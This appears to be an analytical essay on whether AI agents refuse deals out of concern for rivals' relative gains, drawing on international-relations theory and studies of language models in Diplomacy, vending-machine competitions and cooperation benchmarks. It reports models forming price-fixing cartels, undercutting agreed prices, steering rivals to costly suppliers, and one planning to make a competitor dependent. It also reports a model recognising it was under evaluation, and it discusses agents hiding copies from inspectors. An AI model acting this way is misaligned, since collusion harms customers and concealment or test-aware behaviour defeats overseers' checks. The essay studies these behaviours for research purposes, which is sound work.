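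The rival's payoff always rose and fell with the model's own, so these games can't show whether k is 0 or 4. They do show that a value of k estimated from one set of payoffs may not hold for the same game in other units. Anyone running the test with A and B would need to repeat it with 0.03 and 0.06 units, and with 3,000 and 6,000. Han and colleagues also found that all five models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. A long run of defection may therefore be a habit rather than a response to the partner's gains.

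### From conquest to welfare

In all of these games, points stop being useful when the game ends. Diplomacy, a board game about rival European powers, is different because what a player gains in one year helps them attack in the next. Seven players use military units to capture territories called supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. Players may form alliances, but if one player wins, the rest lose.

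*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the board game Diplomacy so that every player can do well. Each year, a player earns welfare points equal to the number of supply centres it controls minus the number of military units it keeps. A player with five centres and five units earns nothing that year, while one with five centres and one unit earns four points. The game ends after a fixed number of years, with no winner. All seven players can therefore prosper by disarming, but a player that disarms is easier to attack.

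Mukobi and colleagues had language models play both versions, and the models took fewer supply centres from one another in the new one. Most of the models they tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, could also reach high scores by disarming together. This was early evidence that changing a game's goal can reduce conflict between language models even when they can still attack. It doesn't show how much of the change came from removing the contest for first place, because under the new rules players also earned fewer points if they kept an army.

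The same models were easy for hostile players to exploit, so they seem to have given less weight to their neighbours' strength than Waltz would expect. Their mistakes may reflect the abilities of models in 2023 more than their goals. An experimenter could measure instrumental concern about relative power by keeping the welfare scoring and comparing games in which players can seize centres with games in which they cannot.

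### Rival vending machines

Newer models have competed in longer and more realistic settings. In *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems run businesses, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to manage for a year. The model's score is the money in its account at the end. In the Arena version, several models can email one another and run machines at the same location, so one model's sales may reduce another's.

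Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for three models in both versions. The solo figures average six runs, and the Arena figures average four games that the three models played against one another.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

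All three models earned less when they had competitors. One would expect that from sharing customers, even if none of them cared how the others did.

The models' conduct is more informative than their balances, though it is still ambiguous. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This looks like an attempt to beat them, but a seller that cared only about its own profit might do the same. The cut reduced its margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64, so selling 2 per cent more bottles would make up for it.

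Forming a cartel and keeping to it suggests, if anything, an interest in absolute gains. A common price floor can raise everyone's profit, and an agent that cared only about its lead would gain nothing from raising all profits equally. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Claude Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. These refusals don't show that it objected to its rivals' gains, because price fixing is usually illegal and its training may have taught it to refuse.

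Some models have tried to make their rivals weaker or more dependent. According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena and steered competitors towards expensive suppliers. Competitors with higher costs have to charge more and lose customers, so even steering them this way could increase the model's own sales.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes a plan that comes closer to a concern with power. Claude Fable 5 wanted to supply a competitor with goods so that it could dictate his prices, which it described as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It openly treated power over a rival as a means to profit. But Fable 5 sought leverage for itself, whereas an agent in A's position would have to turn down a profitable deal for fear that its rival would gain such leverage, and none of these examples shows a model doing that.

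### Framing, memory and suspicion

Many of these results could reflect the wording of the prompt more than any lasting goal. Telling a model about an evaluation, a team or a selfish personality gives it a role, and Han and colleagues' results show that its behaviour may not shift in the expected direction. Prompts also shape what agents do outside the laboratory, so behaviour that depends on them still matters. If a company tells its agent to beat a competitor, the agent may refuse deals that help the competitor. The company could probably prevent this by changing the instruction, which would be much harder if the agent had a terminal concern of its own.

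Models may also repeat what they have read about famous games. Tonini and Galke's neutral labels only partly prevent this, because the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are so well known. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that memory can't fully explain how models play. Its tournaments included other language models and opponents that moved partly at random, so players faced sequences of moves that no text could have prepared them for. The models' play also varied with their opponents and with how likely the match was to continue. This is good evidence that they adapt during a game, but weaker evidence about their motives, since a model could have learned from texts about these games what a sensible player is supposed to want.

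Sometimes a model may simply misread the payoffs. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to maximise its penalties instead of minimising them when the prompt was in Vietnamese and the numbers were a tenth of their usual size. One of the DeepSeek models that Ramamoorthy and colleagues tested compared a loss of 3 points for itself with a loss of 4 for its peer, and wrongly concluded that the peer would be ahead. Before treating a choice as evidence of a preference, experimenters should ask the model who would gain more and what the rival could do with its gains.

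More capable models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they may recognise the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays Andon Labs' account of how Claude Fable 5.2 ran its vending machine. The model knew it was in a test and recalled from the published paper that every product had a set price elasticity, reference price and base level of sales. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and doubted that the businesses it traded with were real. It placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices.

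Such suspicion could distort a test of relative gains in either direction. If A thinks B is fictional, it has no reason to fear B's extra units, so it might let B have 6 when it would refuse a real rival the same amount. If A thinks the experimenters will rank it against B, it might hold B to 3 even though it would not care about B's units in ordinary work.

None of these studies isolates an instrumental concern for relative gains in an AI system. In settings such as Diplomacy and the Arena, a rival could use its gains later, but the experimenters did not vary that ability on its own. In the studies that controlled payoffs closely, the rival's points had no later use. Andon Labs could test for this concern in the Arena by offering one model, before trading begins, a supply contract that would earn it $300 and a competitor $600. In one set of games, the competitor would have to pay out its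 $600 at once. In a second set, it could save the money and later use it to buy up the stock of the model's main supplier. In a third, it could save the money but not buy anything that affected the model. If, compared with the first set, models refused the contract more often in the second but not in the third, they would be refusing because of what their rival could do to them.

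## Agreements that can survive unequal gains

An agent may refuse an unequal deal because its rival could use the gains against it, or because it values being ahead for its own sake. Making the rival harmless addresses only the first reason, so a remedy has to match the reason for the refusal.

| Why A refuses | What might change its mind |
|---|---|
| B may cheat | Repeated dealings and monitoring |
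| B may use its gains to attack | A payment from B, a higher cost of attack, or a promise B can't break |
| A can't tell how strong or aggressive B is | Inspection |
| Each wants the larger share | A rule for dividing the gains |
| B's work undoes A's | A compromise between their goals |
| A wants to be ahead for its own sake | Nearly equal gains |
| Training left A with a habit of refusing | Changes to its training |

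The institutionalists began with repetition and monitoring, which deal only with cheating. If A fears an attack, the simplest remedy may be for B to give some of its gains to A.

### A payment from the stronger side

In the example with a later prize of 30 units, if fighting costs each side 2 units, B attacks after the original deal because it holds 6 of the 9 units and wins a fight two times in three. B would stop gaining from an attack if its chance of winning fell to 17 in 30, or about 57 per cent, because it would then expect 17 − 2 = 15 units from fighting, the same as from sharing the prize. B has that chance when it holds 5.1 of the 9 units. The smallest transfer to A that removes B's reason to attack is therefore 0.9 units, which leaves A with 3.9 and B with 5.1.

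| Outcome | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 16 | 16 |
| Deal, then B attacks | 11 | 24 |
| Deal with a transfer of 0.9 | 18.9 | 20.1 |
| Deal, and B is unable to attack | 18 | 21 |

B would most like to sign, pay nothing and attack, but A won't sign on those terms, so B must choose between 20.1 units with the payment and 16 without a deal. The payment gets smaller as each side loses more from fighting. It is 0.3 units if each side loses 4, and B need not pay anything if each loses 5.

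In discussions of war, the payment often goes the other way, from the expected loser to the expected winner. Baliga and Sjostrom quote a 1985 article in which Brito and Intriligator argue that both sides would usually do better with such a payment and no war. A could try this by offering B more of the prize. But B would want at least 18 of the 30 units, which would leave A with 3 + 12 = 15, less than the 16 it gets by refusing the deal. A should therefore refuse even if it is certain there will be no war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) makes the same point about states in decline, which may attack because they fear the peace they will have to accept later.

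Fearon also noted that a rising state can gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength. He suggested that this explains "compensation" in European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory let others make gains too. B can make A safe by giving away fewer units than it would have to destroy, because a transfer also strengthens A. B would have to destroy about 2.1 units to make A equally safe.

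Once B has its 6 units, it would rather keep them and attack than give A what it owes. But if B hands over that amount in advance, out of the single unit it holds before the deal, A will have 1.9 units to B's 0.1. A would then do better to keep what it received, refuse the deal and attack. The agents could avoid both problems if the deal itself gave A 3.9 units and B 5.1, or if they exchanged resources in steps so small that neither ever held more than 57 per cent of the total. Fearon reported a similar result for territory that makes its owner stronger: war is possible only if the states can't keep adjusting the odds by trading small pieces of land. A discovery can't be traded in pieces, so B would have to compensate A for it with something else.

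### Agreeing on the size of the payment

Any payment between 0.9 and 2.1 units would prevent an attack. B would attack if the payment were lower, and A would attack if it were higher. The agents could still fail to agree on a figure within this range, and institutions may help them settle on one.

In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) replied to Mearsheimer's charge that institutionalists care only about cheating. They pointed out that states often disagree about which of several workable agreements is best. An institution can make one of them stand out, so that each side expects the other to settle on it. For A and B, the obvious choice is a payment of 1.5 units, which leaves both with 4.5.

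Keohane and Martin also argued that institutions can ease the fear of unequal gains by giving states information about who is gaining what, such as how much members of an alliance spend on their armed forces. States that know little about one another may plan for the worst, while better-informed states can accept more of the deals that are likely to benefit them. But information may also confirm a fear. If an inspector reports that an attack would cost B only 2 units, A learns that it was right to worry, though both agents also learn how much B needs to pay.

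B's own claim about what an attack would cost it would be weak evidence. B need not pay anything if that cost is 6 units, so it has a reason to claim that the cost is 6 whatever the truth is. Fearon showed that such costless announcements can leave the other side knowing no more than before. An institution would therefore have to check B's claims, not just pass them on.

Institutions can also balance gains over time or across subjects. Keohane and Martin cite the Falklands War, when members of the European Community linked sanctions against Argentina to a separate dispute over budget contributions. A might likewise accept a gain of 3 to B's 6 now in return for a later deal that favours A. The later deal would have to come before the prize, because B could otherwise attack while still ahead.

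Keohane and Martin conceded that institutions don't matter when there are only two states and their interests conflict completely. They considered this case unimportant, partly because having more partners weakens the relative-gains problem. A and B are in a better position than two such states, since both prefer a peaceful deal to no deal. But an institution that can only measure and advise can't stop B from attacking.

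### Why B's promise is not enough

If B could bind itself not to attack, it would not need to give A anything and would end with 21 units instead of 20.1. So B should be willing to spend up to 0.9 units on making its promise believable.

States find this hard because of the commitment problem. Fearon argued that it can make them fight even when they agree about who would win, understand each other's motives perfectly and both want to avoid a war. He compared them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back.

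Fearon described three situations that produce the problem, and Powell (2006) argued that all three share the same basic mechanism. The first is a large advantage for whoever strikes first. If an attacker's units count double and fighting uses up 2 units, no division of the 9 units would keep both A and B from attacking, so a side payment can't help. The second is an expected change in power. The third is a dispute over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939, for example, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted in order to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared that he would use the advantage to demand more, and their refusal led to a war that Fearon thinks both sides wanted to avoid.

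### Reading a rival's code

Artificial agents might be able to make promises that states can't. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton suggests that AI systems with general abilities could let rivals inspect copies of them until the rivals understood what the systems had committed to do.

Game theorists have studied an extreme version, in which each player is a program that reads the other's source code before it acts. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe a simple program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but they would defect if their code differed by one character. A more flexible program cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

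Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two of these flexible programs cooperate when they meet, provided they can search through long enough proofs, even though each seems to need a proof about the other first. An opponent can't exploit such a program, because the program cooperates only after proving that the opponent will too. This conditional commitment needs no outside enforcement once the programs are running. In the example, A could sign if it proved that B's program would never attack.

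Real agents will usually see only part of one another. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this by giving each program a set of probabilities about which program it faced. In their experiments, more transparency allowed the programs to sustain more cooperation.

Language models can already interpret the code of simple strategies fairly well. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled every name in the code. Programs that acted partly at random were harder to predict.

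An inspection that is right 88 per cent of the time, for peaceful and hostile agents alike, could be accurate enough for A. When fighting costs 2 units, A should sign if it thinks the chance of an attack is below two in seven. If the inspection clears B, A can sign as long as it thought beforehand that B was less than about 75 per cent likely to be hostile.

But a hostile B would try to look peaceful, so the inspection might fail when A most needed it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some models to deceive their opponents, and these models wrote programs that used feints but did not score much better than their opponents. This is mildly encouraging, though a single undetected attack could do far more damage than a few lost points.

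### What an inspection can miss

The programs in these studies are short, and nothing else can overrule them. An AI agent's goals are more likely to be somewhere in a large neural network. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, a forum post, compares AI systems reading one another's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at one another's brain scans. B could hand its decision about the prize to a short program that A can read, but A would also have to know that B could not switch the program off.

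An agent may find it hard to make itself understood, even when it wants to. Clifton points out that others might be able to discover how willing a complex agent is to fight only by running computationally demanding simulations of what it would do in many situations. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an advanced system might change its own goals to bargain and make promises more effectively. This would help only if others could at least partly observe those goals.

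A might also inspect the wrong copy. B could present one that will never attack while another, with different goals, runs on machines A doesn't know about. It is much harder for A to establish that B has no other copies than to examine the one it is shown. A peaceful copy may also change if B, or someone who gains control of it, later retrains it. A would have to repeat its inspections faster than B could change its goals and prepare an attack.

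Copies could let artificial agents prove their strength without giving away their plans, which states have struggled to do. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan had good reasons to think that Russia underestimated the Japanese army. Fearon explains that the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply told them so, and that revealing its war plans would have made them less likely to work. Clifton suggests that artificial agents could send copies to inspect each other and report back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. A might learn that B's chance of winning was 67 per cent without learning where its own defences were weak. Both sides would need to be sure that the copies could not send back anything more.

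Agents that can make more credible promises can also make more credible threats. B could commit to paying no more than 0.9 units while A commits to accepting no less than 1.5. Either payment would prevent conflict, but the agents would have no deal. Clifton proposes that agents attach a fallback to each commitment, so that they move to another round of bargaining if their demands are incompatible. He also warns that making commitments slightly more credible could increase the losses from conflict, by encouraging agents to make threats that they then carry out.

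### A successor with merged goals

Clifton also suggests a "value handshake", in which the agents jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. A and B could transfer all their units to this successor, which would use half the prize for A's goals and half for B's. If they then shut themselves down, neither would be left to attack the other. A successor would also help agents whose work conflicts. If A makes paperclips and B destroys them, the successor could stop both activities and use the saved resources for other things that either agent values.

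A hidden copy could still undo the arrangement. Suppose B secretly keeps some units and a copy of itself, and the copy fights the successor for the whole prize, using up 2 units. If the copy loses, the successor still spends 15 units on B's goals, so B risks little. Counting only the copy's own losses, B gains from the attack if it hides more than 1.2 of the 9 units. The agents should therefore design the successor to abandon the goals of anyone who cheats. B would then have to hide more than 5.1 units to gain from an attack, which would be much harder to conceal.

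Building a successor also takes time, so an agent that stops to design one may fall behind a rival that keeps gathering resources. Clifton adds that AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can design successors or understand one another's inner workings. During that period, they might be no better than people at keeping the peace.

### When power changes too quickly

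A bargain that is safe today may not be safe after one side grows stronger. In Fearon's model, a state in decline can attack now or accept worse terms later. Let p₁ be its rival's present chance of winning a war and p₂ the rival's chance from the next period onwards. The declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is its cost of war, measured in periods' worth of whatever the states are disputing. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the two are evenly matched now. If the rival's chance will rise to 55 per cent, the declining state never attacks. If it will rise to two in three, the state attacks unless war would cost it at least ten periods' worth.

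Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this reasoning to conflict between AI systems and people, but its points about timing hold for any two parties. Sudden jumps in power are more dangerous than gradual growth, because rational rivals can keep adjusting a bargain to small changes. A fast shift also leaves the weaker side less time to find allies or negotiate. Some bargains are about power itself, as when one party wants permission to improve its own abilities. Any compromise that allows some improvement then also makes that party stronger.

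A jump in power can make a bargain that relies on a side payment fail. Suppose B might find a way to make each of its units count double in a fight. A would need a payment of at least 2.4 units to be safe after the discovery. But if B never made the discovery, a payment that large would give A a reason to attack, so no fixed payment is safe in both cases. The agents could adjust the payment after the discovery, but only if B still had to bargain by then.

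### Testing mechanisms on language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of getting language models to cooperate. Tewolde summarises the results for the Cooperative AI Foundation in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*. Six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two, made more than 50,000 decisions in five cooperation problems, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game about contributing to a shared pot. Each model was told to maximise its own points.

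In the repetition condition, players met the same partner repeatedly. In the reputation conditions, they changed partners and saw either the new partner's record or that record plus the records of its former partners. A mediator was a third party that would choose a player's move if the player let it. A contract made players pay one another depending on what they did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use.

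The table gives average scores over four of the problems, where 0 means everyone defected and 1 means everyone cooperated. A model can score above 1 by receiving payments or exploiting others. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Average | Lowest and highest model | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 and 0.14 | 0.02 |
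| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 and 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 0.32 | 0.20 and 0.40 | Not available |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.23 | 0.09 and 0.32 | Not available |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.24 and 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 and 1.14 | 1.00 |

Contracts produced the most cooperation at first, but also the largest gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring models. GPT-4o scored lowest under both repetition and contracts. It earned slightly less with contracts than with repetition, while the best model earned far more. An agent in GPT-4o's place would have had a reason to prefer repetition, and a further reason if it cared about relative gains. Some of the gap probably reflects skill, since GPT-4o was the oldest model and often chose badly.

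Tewolde and colleagues proved that every mechanism except the simpler form of reputation can sustain any outcome that all players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, the game must also be likely enough to continue. The differences in the table therefore show how well the models used each mechanism. They suggest that contracts and mediators may have done well because these make the right choice easier to see, and caution that other versions of the same mechanisms could rank differently.

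None of these games lets one side's gains threaten the other, because a player that scored more in one round was no stronger in the next. Full cooperation also always gave the players equal scores, so no model faced a choice like 3 and 6. The models almost never gave competitiveness as a reason for their decisions, but their instructions gave them no reason to compete. The results are good evidence about overcoming the temptation to defect, but they don't test A's worry about B's strength. An experimenter could test it by letting players use points from one round to seize points in the next.

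The two best mechanisms also depend on enforcement, which anarchy lacks. A contract that fined B more than 3 units for attacking would remove B's reason to attack when fighting costs 2, but someone would have to collect the fine from an agent that had just won a fight. Repeated play needs no enforcer, though it stops working if one player can eliminate the other.

### Agents that want to be ahead

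If A cares about its position for its own sake, it refuses the original deal when its relative-gains weight, k, is above 2/3, even with a perfect guarantee against attack. A payment can help, but it may need to be larger than what would satisfy a fearful agent. After a transfer of 0.9, A gains 2.9 units and B gains 4.1, so A refuses only if k is above about 2.4.

If B also wants to be ahead, it is harder to deter, because winning a fight gives it a lead as well as the prize. Clifton similarly notes that spite makes fewer settlements look better than conflict, because harm to the other side partly makes up for an agent's own losses. The table shows how much of the 7 units created by the deal must go to the agent that gets less, assuming that both agents have the same k and that each loses 2 units if they fight.

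| k | If neither can attack | If either can attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | More than 0 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 3.30 |
| 4 | 3.11 | 3.43 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 3.47 |

At k = 10, one of the agents would prefer to fight if the division moved more than about 0.03 units from an equal 3.5 each. The agents would therefore need to forecast their gains very accurately, which would be especially hard if they were agreeing to share a discovery.

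They would also have to agree on what counts as equal. Suppose A starts with 10 units and B with 5, and A cares strongly about the ratio of their holdings while B cares strongly about the difference. A would insist on 2 new units for every one that B gets, and B would refuse because this would put it further behind.
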